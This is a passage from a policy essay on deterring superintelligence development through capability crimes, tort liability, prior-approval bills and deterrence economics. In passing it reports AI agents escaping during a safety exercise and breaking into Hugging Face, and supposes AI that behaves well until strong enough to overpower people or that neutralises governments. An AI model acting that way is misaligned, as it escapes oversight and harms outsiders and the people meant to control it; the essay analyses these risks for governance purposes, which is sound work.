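1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause a catastrophe if they could. At a rate of one in a million, the risk that someone does so is about 0.001 percent if ten people have the capability, 63 percent if a million do, and more than 99 percent if five million do. If one act is enough to ruin everyone, punishing that person afterwards saves nobody. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because the number needed for a catastrophe could be anything from one to many thousands.

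Secrecy fails when someone else makes the same discovery, and materials can't be controlled if they are everywhere. For the worst cases, this leaves what Bostrom calls preventive policing, watching people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing a destructive act. It would also need strong global governance, because one state that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others.

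Bostrom illustrates the drawbacks of mass surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it flags. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom concedes that the system could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and that even building it only for emergencies would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He doesn't decide whether the protection would be worth these risks, and he leaves open whether any technology dangerous enough to require it exists.

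*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The risk does depend heavily on how many do. If only one person in a billion would do it, a million capable people would produce a risk of 0.1 percent. But that risk would rise as more people became capable.

Today's AI developers aren't part of the apocalyptic residual, since they are few and hope to benefit from what they build. In a note, Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in a different category, where powerful actors have incentives to take risks with everyone's safety. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Penalties may influence these developers because they have careers and liberty to lose. For this category, Bostrom recommends coordination between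 states. The apocalyptic residual becomes important if building the system gets cheap enough for millions of people. Controlling chips can delay that without putting a camera on everyone.

### When chips no longer hold people back

Supporters of capability crimes can reply that the delay is temporary. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues also assume, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could then train it in a week. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which MIRI's team considers morally undesirable even if it proves possible. By then a state could regulate only people and the abilities of their systems, so it would need a capability crime and might as well create one now.

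MIRI's main answer is to slow algorithmic progress itself through the research restrictions. The worry includes sudden jumps as well as steady improvement. By one estimate in the draft, the Transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and another such invention might come with little warning. A method unlike today's neural networks might need few specialised chips. Bostrom makes a similar case for discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a smaller and more efficient process would remove one of the main obstacles to making a bomb.

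The other answer is to keep adjusting the thresholds. The Technical Body would test models trained under its supervision to learn what a given amount of computation can now achieve. If delay would be dangerous, its director could lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would instead let a majority of a fifteen-member council decide. Giving each power a veto probably makes the treaty easier for them to accept, but it also makes the thresholds more likely to fall behind the technology.

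The research restrictions make punishment more important again. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Against such a group, the treaty relies on interviews, informants and the penalties of Article IX. The British bill's method is similar, since it involves prosecuting people who improve a precursor skill. The treaty's offence comes earlier, because someone could commit it by developing a training method without ever producing a capable model.

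AI systems that do research also make enforcement harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by much, so inspectors could safely let them run. That judgement covered only the models of 2025, and some large technology companies were already saying that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. If approved models can do forbidden research, inspectors must examine what each one is working on, and Scher and colleagues warn that this kind of verification could become more expensive or even impossible.

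## The case for liability and prior approval instead of a capability crime

A capability crime and a cap on chips would both stop some AI work. Other proposals would let the work continue but make developers pay for the danger they create or satisfy an examiner before they release a model. Some people who favour these proposals think AI could cause a catastrophe but still don't want a ban.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

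The main liability proposal comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that tort law, which lets people sue whoever harmed them, directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers profit from frontier AI while outsiders bear much of the risk. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore take too many risks, much as a power station burns too much coal if it pays nothing for the smoke.

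Current American law does little to correct this. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, meant to punish or deter (Weil, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, 2024).

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* proposes replacing the negligence test with strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. The paper notes that the law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger this way, because those activities are dangerous even when done carefully. The change would matter for AI because, under negligence, a victim can't easily show which precaution the developer should have taken if nobody knows how to make a system reliably safe.

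Strict liability alone would still not cover most of the expected harm. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that most of this harm lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller accidents that they can afford to compensate.

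Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent. Over the agent's working life there is a 20 percent chance that it breaks into another firm's network and causes $50 million of damage. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the same weakness leads to a catastrophe that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the catastrophe would be a loss of $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $1 billion. Ordinary compensation gives the company an expected bill of only $10 million, which is 20 percent of $50 million. To make it face the rest, a court would set punitive damages *D* for the smaller accident so that

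*p* × *D* = *q* × *L*

where *p* is the chance of the accident, *q* the chance of the catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause. Here *D* is $1 billion divided by 0.2, or $5 billion. The accident would cost the company $5.05 billion in all, and its expected bill before release would be $1.01 billion, equal to the whole expected harm.

Suppose that $200 million of extra safety work would halve both risks. Under ordinary compensation the work saves the company $5 million in expected damages, so a company that cares only about profit won't do it. Under Weil's rule the work saves $505 million, so the same company will. The company makes this calculation before release, which is why Weil expects the rule to prevent disasters as well as punish accidents.

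Weil would also make liability insurance compulsory. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would propose insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to buy this insurance before anything went wrong, which would make the capabilities that a ban would forbid more expensive to have. Insurers would want to know what a model could do because their own money would be at stake.

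### The need for survivable accidents

The formula's weakness is that the required damages grow as the smaller accident becomes less likely. If the chance of that accident were 0.1 percent instead of 20 percent, *D* would be $1 trillion, which a developer probably couldn't pay. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to overpower people, there would be few small accidents beforehand, perhaps none, and nobody would be able to sue after the first serious failure.

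Weil can reply that the rule can affect a developer's decisions before any such accident happens, because the developer only has to expect one. That is true, but the developer also has to believe that a court would award $5 billion for $50 million of damage, and executives could reasonably doubt that until a court has done so. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is a hundred times the compensation.

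Developers might also eliminate the warnings without reducing the danger behind them. Suppose the company finds a patch that cuts the chance of a break-in from 20 percent to 2 percent but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. If punitive damages stay at $5 billion, its expected bill falls from $1.01 billion to $101 million. Weil concedes this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes giving heavy weight to elasticity, meaning how far the catastrophic risk falls when a developer reduces the smaller harm. Damages would be high for accidents that a developer can prevent only by making the system safer in general, and low for those that a narrow patch would prevent.

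That would make patches less profitable, but a court would have to decide which failures share a cause with a disaster that has never happened. It would also have to estimate *q*, on which experts differ enormously, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too large. The rule depends on accidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The escape harmed an outsider, the company could presumably pay for the damage, and the loss of control might have been far worse. Even in this case, two honest experts could disagree by a factor of a thousand about how close it came to catastrophe.

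Weil calls these prescriptions controversial, but wrote in 2024 that most objections came from people who doubted either the catastrophic risk or the plan's political prospects. People who want to use tort law also disagree about its role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until the government has a proper regulator, whereas Weil wants it to be central. One point in favour of the gap-filler view is that a regulator can block a release, while damages only make it expensive.

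### Three federal bills

Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would each create such a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

The least prescriptive proposal is the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on private examiners called independent verification organisations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to retain a verifier, which could see their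 unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company wouldn't need a favourable verdict before releasing a model, but a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable periods of 90 days on a full one. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the audit and reporting rules, and up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order. Wilfully defying an emergency order would also be a crime. The verifiers would face less pressure.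 According to PolicyRisk, the July bill would give them broad immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would bar anyone from releasing an advanced model without a regulator's approval. Independent organisations would do the checking here too. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require every such company to have them. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

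The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators stationed inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally and again before public release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, a rule that resembles Weil's strict liability and might have applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

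Breaking a prior approval rule is easier to prove in court than a capability crime. Prosecutors only have to show that the developer released a covered model without approval, whereas convicting someone of building superintelligence requires proving what the system can do. Prior approval still needs penalties, because a developer could fail to apply.

The examination itself is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses a framework proposed by OpenAI, warns that an approval requirement is only as effective as the responsible agency's ability, in staff and tools, to keep up with every frontier release. OpenAI's framework gives this role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could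 be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This supports SAFE's approach over the other two. The institute also regards liability as the backstop that would give the other duties consequences, and criticises OpenAI's framework for stating liability as a single principle without a workable standard.

Approval also comes late. Examiners test a finished model, whose weights someone could already have stolen, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Rules that apply only above a threshold of training compute could also miss capable models. The July FRONTIER summary lets officials raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but mentions no power to lower it, so as algorithms improve, newcomers could build equally capable models that fall outside the rules. Under SAFE, the emergency power to halt models would start almost at once, but most other measures would take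 effect only after 18 months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers would by then need only about a fifth of the computation to match a given model.

### Whether a ban costs more than it prevents

Opponents of a ban argue that it would give up benefits, send the work elsewhere and hand officials too much power. A strict precursor rule stops lawful developers from building the systems that are best at research, which are also the most likely to help with medicine or computer security. Liability and prior approval let such a system proceed if its benefits justify its risks, and the July FRONTIER bill requires verifiers to apply that test.

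How much the difference matters depends on the risk. If the worst outcome is the death of all eight billion people, the loss at $10 million per life is $80 quadrillion. A one percent chance of that is an expected loss of $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output. A verifier who accepted the one percent estimate would have to find almost any model unacceptable, so the approval law would work much like a ban. By the same arithmetic, a ban that gave up $10 trillion of benefits would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 8,000.

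The complaint about displacement is more damaging, because it suggests a ban might not lower the risk at all. Careful companies would obey, while others might continue abroad or in secret. If those others were more reckless than the companies that stopped, the ban would lose the benefits and increase the danger. President Trump makes a version of this argument about China when he describes superintelligence as a race that America must win. According to Roll Call, Casar says people inside and outside the technology industry have a narrower objection, to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

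The Alliance for Secure AI, which stopped short of endorsing the Sanders–Casar bill, also wants to address competition between countries. Three weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, the Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called for Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to agree on an enforceable and verifiable deal. The Alliance's domestic demands appear in a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and signed by both groups along with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and others. The signatories describe the risks from advanced AI as catastrophic and plausibly existential. They ask for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, but not for a ban. They present these demands as a minimum, so signing the letter isn't evidence that a group opposes a ban.

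Reason makes the argument about official power from a libertarian position. It argues that the Sanders–Casar ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence covers AI already in use and punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. It also points out that people could dispute whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it. Under such wording, much depends on which projects prosecutors pursue.

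Supporters of the ban have answers to all three complaints. Casar says that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he shares the hope for medical breakthroughs. The bill would also direct the new AI department to work with the State Department on an international ban, so its sponsors don't intend America to stop alone forever. Supporters could add that if America leads China "by a lot", as Trump told the United Nations, it can stop for a while as it negotiates without falling behind. This argument is weaker if the talks fail, because the lead would shrink throughout the pause.

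Supporters of a capability crime can reply that licensing gives officials at least as much discretion, since they write the standards and decide who meets them. But a developer who misjudges a vague licensing standard usually loses time and money, whereas misjudging a vague criminal definition may lead to prison.

Sanders's more basic reply is that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more advanced. Damages and approvals both assume that someone can estimate a system's danger and keep it contained in the meantime. Someone can reject that assumption for superintelligence but accept it for lesser systems, as the Sanders–Casar bill does by requiring companies to submit plans before developing advanced AI and to get final approval before releasing it to the public. The remaining disagreement is over whether any kind of system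 should be off-limits for regulators to approve.

SAFE comes close to creating a capability crime. It would let CAISI require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, the first precursor on the Sanders–Casar list. The practical difference is that CAISI could relax such a limit by changing its own requirements, whereas only Congress could repeal the crime.

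## When a threat of punishment can prevent an unrecoverable act

Both a criminal ban and an approval rule rely on developers fearing the consequences of disobeying. Economists have studied this kind of deterrence since the 1960s, mostly for offences such as theft and speeding, which leave courts still able to punish the offender. Much of the disagreement over capability bans is about how well their findings apply to a violation that could leave courts unable to punish the offender, or anyone at all.

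### Weighing the gain against the penalty

The standard account is an article that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968 and later reprinted, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker treats crime as a choice like any other. People offend if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker writes the expected value of an offence as

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

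where *Y* is the gain, *f* the punishment, *p* the chance of conviction and *U* the value the person puts on each result. The gain includes psychological rewards as well as money, so it could cover a scientist's wish to be first. Becker converts a prison term into money by adding lost earnings to the value of lost freedom, which means that the same sentence costs a highly paid executive more than it costs most people.

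For someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk, the formula becomes much simpler. If *G* is what the crime offers beyond the best lawful alternative, the threat deters when

*p* × *f* > *G*

For a person who is neutral about risk, doubling the chance of conviction deters as much as doubling the sentence. A higher chance of conviction has more effect on people who enjoy risk, and a longer sentence has more effect on people who dislike it. If the founders of AI companies tend to enjoy risk, better detection would deter them more than longer sentences would. That they do seems plausible, but it is only a guess.

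Becker takes for granted that the court will still be there to pass sentence. To drop that assumption, let *s* be the share of outcomes in which a court could still punish the developer, and let *p* be the chance that it does so in those outcomes. The condition becomes

*p* × *s* × *f* > *G*

For theft, *s* is practically 1, but for superintelligence it could be much lower. If the project succeeds overwhelmingly, the developer controls a system that, by the British draft's definition, can neutralise the police and the government, so nobody could arrest the developer without the developer's consent. If the project ends in catastrophe, there may be no court or defendant left. Punishment remains possible if the project fails without causing a catastrophe, investigators find it early, or the system turns out to be illegal but containable.

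Economists usually study enforcement failures in which the defendant can't pay or isn't caught. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) separates these two problems, which earlier writers had treated as one. A developer who has built a superintelligence might be rich and known to everyone, and still face no penalty.

An example shows how much *s* matters. Suppose a developer would willingly serve up to five years in prison to have a project, and the sentence is 20 years. If the chance of punishment is 50 percent in every outcome, the expected sentence is 10 years, so the developer obeys the law. If the chance is 30 percent and a court could act in only half the outcomes, the overall chance is 15 percent and the expected sentence is three years, so the developer goes ahead.

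At those odds, the sentence would have to exceed 33 years to deter. Confiscating the gain on conviction would help only a little. If the gain is spread evenly over the outcomes, confiscation lowers its expected value from 5 to 4.25, which is still more than the expected punishment of 3. If a court could act in fewer than a quarter of the outcomes, a 20-year sentence would fail to deter even if conviction were certain in every one of those.

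Assuming an even spread of rewards also makes confiscation look more effective than it probably is. The developer's largest rewards likely come with overwhelming success, when the court can do least, so confiscation would recover mainly the smaller gains.

### Defendants who can't lose enough

Penalties also have a ceiling, because nobody can lose more than they have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats the threat of a $100,000 judgment exactly like the threat of a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it stands to lose only the $100 million.

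A leading AI company is very rich, but it might do more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion risks a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The company can lose at most $1 trillion, so the other $9 trillion does not influence its decisions. Raising the legal damages from $10 trillion to $100 trillion would not deter it any further.

Imprisonment partly solves this problem. Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies because people who would risk all their assets may not risk their freedom, although prisons are costly to society. But once a sentence lasts for the rest of a person's life, the state can't lengthen it by describing the crime as more serious, and the British draft already reaches that limit.

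Compulsory insurance, which Weil proposes for AI developers, is another of Shavell's remedies. Companies with few assets relative to the harm they could cause have little reason to insure voluntarily, since most of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on others. If the law requires them to insure, they pay for the whole expected loss through the premium, provided the insurer can afford to cover it. The premium also encourages care if the insurer can see how careful they are. If the insurer can't, full coverage removes the reason to be careful. In Shavell's example, a utility with $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy might skip extra inspections and staff training that its insurer wouldn't notice, even though it might have paid for them if its own $200 million had been at risk.

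An AI insurer could more easily check whether a company secures its model weights than whether its managers take warnings seriously. The insurer, like its client, could not pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of money is a cruder solution. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such a requirement can shut out poorer companies that would have been worth allowing. No realistic minimum would cover a catastrophe that large either.

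Shavell had already asked when such limits make it better to regulate behaviour directly. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Liability leaves decisions to the people who usually know their own circumstances best, but regulation works even on a company that expects never to pay damages.

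A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), puts this into mathematics. A company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

*x* + *a*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *a*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* the chance of a lawsuit after one, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. For society the right amount minimises *x* + *a*(*x*) × *h*. The company therefore spends too little whenever it might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay for the harm.

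In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of damage depending on the company, and the regulator must set one standard for all companies. If each company has $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued, liability works better than a standard, and combining liability with a low standard works best. The standard works best when each company has $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of being sued, and adding liability doesn't improve the result.

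Even in that weaker case, the most dangerous company faces an expected payment of $30,000 after an accident that costs $100,000, or 30 percent of the harm. The $1 trillion AI company, with the same 50 percent chance of a lawsuit after a $10 trillion catastrophe, faces an expected payment of 5 percent of the harm. The comparison is rough, because the exact point where regulation becomes better than damages depends on how much care reduces the risk, but it favours regulation for the worst outcomes.

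Shavell's argument gives weaker support to a criminal ban, because his model assumes that every company meets the standard before it operates. He notes that imperfect enforcement wouldn't change the analysis in an essential way, but a ban that only threatens prison has its own dilution problem, since the expected sentence depends on *p* and *s*. The argument also leaves room for liability for smaller accidents, because developers can pay for those.

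### Punishing the deed before the harm

The state can avoid part of the problem by acting earlier. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies legal methods partly by when they take effect, and *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) develops the scheme with examples. The state can prevent an act, for example by fencing a reservoir to keep polluters out. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, such as by convicting someone who shoots at another person and misses. Or it can step in only after harm occurs, as accident law generally does.

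The state can deter an act with a much smaller threat if it punishes the act itself instead of waiting for harm. Suppose an act brings the offender a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state punishes only after harm, the offender must stand to lose at least 500, because a tenth of 500 is 50. If the state always punishes the act, a loss of 50 is enough. Similarly, suppose a developer thinks an illegal project is worth five years in prison, and the project has a 10 percent chance of causing harm. If the state punished only after harm, the sentence would have to be 50 years, even assuming that conviction was certain and the courts survived. If every violation led to conviction, a sentence of slightly over five years would be enough.

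This is the strongest theoretical argument for making precursor work a crime. Criminalizing that work allows a smaller penalty and brings the developer to court while *s* is still close to 1, since a system that can only hack networks or speed up research hasn't yet overpowered anyone. Both superintelligence bills follow this logic.

The drawback of acting early is that officials must judge danger before there is any harm to learn from. Shavell argues that the less the state knows about an act compared with the person committing it, the better it is to wait for harm before punishing. If officials can't tell who will misuse a gun, it may be wiser to punish people who brandish one than to ban everyone from carrying one. A ban on all AI systems with a precursor ability is closer to a ban on carrying guns than to a punishment for brandishing them. AI developers know more than officials about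 how their models behave, which would normally favour waiting for harm, but the evidence from an unrecoverable violation would arrive too late to use.

Existing safety regulation deals with this by covering only what officials can judge with confidence. Shavell observes that fire rules require sprinklers and marked exits but usually don't specify how much wood a hotel may store in its basement, because a regulator would have trouble setting the right amount. Likewise, an inspector can check a count of training operations without understanding the whole business, but would have trouble judging whether a model could materially speed up AI research.

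Physical prevention also works regardless of anyone's motives. A fence stops polluters who don't fear fines, and a lack of chips stops developers who don't fear prison. Prevention can be extremely expensive, as putting a police officer in every car would be. But there are only a few leading AI developers, so similar supervision of them may be affordable. The SAFE AI Act's plan to station government evaluators inside AI companies comes close to this.

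### Why small breaches shouldn't carry the maximum penalty

If courts can punish only early offences, lawmakers may be tempted to attach the heaviest penalties to them. The economist George Stigler explains the danger in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), a reprint of a 1970 article. If a state executes people for minor assault, an attacker has no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Stigler calls the extra discouragement from each larger crime marginal deterrence, and argues that expected penalties must rise with the gains so that nobody profits by moving up to a larger offence.

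The bills of September 2026 are hard to reconcile with this, because each sets the same maximum penalty for developing superintelligence as for a lesser offence, such as breaking the American pause or automating AI research in Britain.

Suppose a developer has already built an illegal precursor system. The sentence is 20 years and the chance of conviction is 30 percent, so the expected sentence is six years. Building superintelligence carries the same 20-year sentence, but in half of the outcomes the court could no longer punish the developer, so the expected sentence falls to three years. The developer would have a reason to continue even if superintelligence offered no other benefit. Lowering the precursor sentence to five years would reduce its expected value to 1.5 years, so continuing would add 1.5 years to the expected sentence instead of subtracting three. But it would also do less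 to deter developers from building the precursor.

To give violators a reason to stop, the law could keep a heavy sentence for the precursor offence but reduce it sharply for a developer who reports the violation and hands over the system. In the example, the reduced sentence would have to be below three years, and lower still if the developer wanted superintelligence for its own sake. The British draft creates similar incentives through leniency for developers who report accidents and an additional fine for each day that a company's offence continues.

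Equal maximum sentences don't always produce equal expected sentences. Judges can give less than the maximum, and Stigler expects the state to pursue larger crimes more tenaciously, which raises the chance of conviction. The best penalties also depend on how the authorities search. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* distinguishes specific enforcement, which targets one kind of offence, from general enforcement, which can uncover many kinds, as a police patrol does. If all enforcement is specific, extreme penalties for every offence can be the best policy under broad assumptions, but if it is all general, penalties should start low and increase with the harm. An inspector inside an AI company would probably notice small and large breaches alike, which favours graded penalties. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* reaches a similar result for people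 who will commit some offence whatever the law does. When every act carries the same chance of arrest, steeper grading leads them to choose less harmful acts.

Convicting innocent people also weakens deterrence because, as Stigler notes, it narrows the difference between obeying the law and breaking it. Suppose a developer who violates a ban faces a 50 percent chance of a 20-year sentence, but one who tries to comply still faces a 10 percent chance of the same sentence because the definition is vague. Violating the ban then adds eight years to the expected sentence instead of ten. If prosecutors could plausibly charge every leading company under a broad precursor rule, each would have less reason to stay careful.

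### Why one failure matters

Criminal law ordinarily tolerates some crime. Becker argues that a society should permit the number of offences that minimises its total losses, including the damage from crime and the cost of catching and punishing offenders. Beyond some point, another police officer costs more than the damage from the crimes the officer would prevent. Stigler similarly describes the goal of enforcement as the amount of compliance a society can afford, and expects near-complete enforcement only for crimes of enormous importance.

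Becker remarks that if deterrence were the only aim, a state could raise the chance of conviction close to 1 and set the punishment above the gain from the violation. Cost normally prevents this, but it matters much less when the violation would be unrecoverable. If human extinction counts as a loss of $80 quadrillion, reducing its probability by one in a million is worth $80 billion. But the theory gives little guidance about losses as final as extinction. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh observed that economists have said relatively little about the possibility of having no future in which to make choices.

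Counting violations makes the difference from ordinary crime clearer. Suppose *N* actors are able to build a banned system, each has a chance *v* of violating the ban in any year, and the authorities stop a share *c* of violations within the intervention window. The probability of getting through *T* years without an unstopped violation is

[1 − *v* × (1 − *c*)]^(*N* × *T*)

If 20 actors each have a 1 percent chance of violating the ban in any given year, the probability of no violation in 30 years is 0.99^600 (20 actors times 30 years), or about 0.2 percent. If the authorities stop 90 percent of violations in time, the probability that none gets through is about 55 percent. If they stop 99 percent, it is about 94 percent.

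| Capable actors | None stopped in time | 90% stopped in time | 99% stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 86% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 55% | 94% |
| 200 | practically 0 | 0.2% | 55% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't a forecast. Nobody has measured the 1 percent. The calculation assumes that actors decide independently, that their number and their yearly chance stay the same, that a failed attempt has no effect on later ones, and that every unstopped violation is unrecoverable.

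Different assumptions can change the estimate a great deal. If a discovery tempted all 20 actors in the same year, and none were tempted in other years, the chance of 30 years without a violation would be 74 percent, although the authorities might then have to stop 20 projects at once. A foiled attempt might also frighten governments into stricter enforcement. Cheaper training would raise the risk by increasing the number of capable actors, some of whom might be people Bostrom thinks no penalty would deter.

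In the formula, deterrence and interception have the same effect. A threat that lowers each actor's yearly chance of attempting a violation from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the probability of safety to 55 percent, as does stopping 90 percent of violations. Doing both raises it to 94 percent. Punishment can therefore help a lot, but relying on it alone would be reckless. With 20 actors and no deterrence, a state would have to stop about 998 of every 1,000 violations to be 99 percent confident of safety over 30 years. The table also supports acting while there are few developers, because going from 20 capable actors to 200 cancels the benefit of stopping nine out of ten violations.

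### Developers who believe their system is safe

The danger of a system that could kill its makers may not deter people from building it. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains that the personal downside of running such a risk can be small relative to the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually strongly about humanity's future. Competition makes the downside seem smaller still, because a developer who expects a rival to build the same system anyway would see little safety benefit in holding back.

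Many developers may not think they are risking a disaster, because they sincerely believe that their methods work and that critics exaggerate. Threatening to punish them if a disaster occurs does very little to deter them. Suppose the real chance of a disaster is 10 percent and the penalty for causing one is 50 years in prison. The expected sentence is then five years, but a developer who puts the chance at 0.1 percent expects a sentence of about 18 days.

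A penalty for the violation doesn't have this weakness, because the developer doesn't need to accept that the system is dangerous, only to know that building it is illegal and that the authorities may find out. Optimism can even strengthen the threat. Someone who expects no catastrophe also expects the courts to survive, and so may put *s* close to 1. A 30 percent chance of a 20-year sentence is then an expected penalty of six years, enough to outweigh a gain worth five years. For someone who expects to be beyond the reach of the courts in half of the outcomes, the expected penalty is only three years.

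However, optimists also tend to expect larger gains, because they don't subtract the chance of disaster. If the same developer would accept up to eight years in prison for the project, the threat fails. Some may expect to be forgiven if they succeed, reasoning that no government would imprison people who had just cured cancer. For them, *s* falls again at the successful end of the range.

Shavell's theory supports earlier intervention when the state understands a danger better than the people creating it. Telling them about the danger would be cheaper, but AI developers have heard the warnings and disagree with them. In one version of the numerical example in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, only the regulator knows the size of part of the harm, which companies expect to be $10,000. If companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit,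 the best safety standard requires them to spend $70 on care when their estimate is right and $81 when the hidden harm is $20,000. If there is no hidden harm, the best policy is no standard.

The case for overruling optimists therefore depends on the state being right about the risk. Sobel thinks it is already clear that nobody can control a superintelligence. A developer who believes someone can will see a ban as a serious mistake, and deterrence theory can't be used to determine who is right.

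The threat can also work through people who don't share the leader's confidence. Suppose a project needs ten specialists it can't replace, and each has a 30 percent chance of leaving because of the law. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. The more such specialists a project needs, the more likely the threat is to stop it, although a larger number of separate projects makes it harder to stop them all. The effect is weaker if colleagues persuade one another to stay, if the company can hire replacements, or if AI systems take over the specialists' work.

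Another kind of optimist accepts that superintelligence is dangerous but doesn't believe the company's model is anywhere near it. This developer doesn't expect to break the law, so a penalty for deliberate violations has no effect. Liability for recklessness, which both bills include, can still give the developer a reason to investigate before training further, but the investigation will help only if it can reveal how capable the model is.

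## Telling whether a system has crossed the line

A duty to investigate before training further helps only if someone can find out what a model can do. Everyone who has to apply a capability ban faces this difficulty, because a developer must know where the line is to stay behind it, and a jury must be sure that a particular system crossed it.

### The demand for precise thresholds

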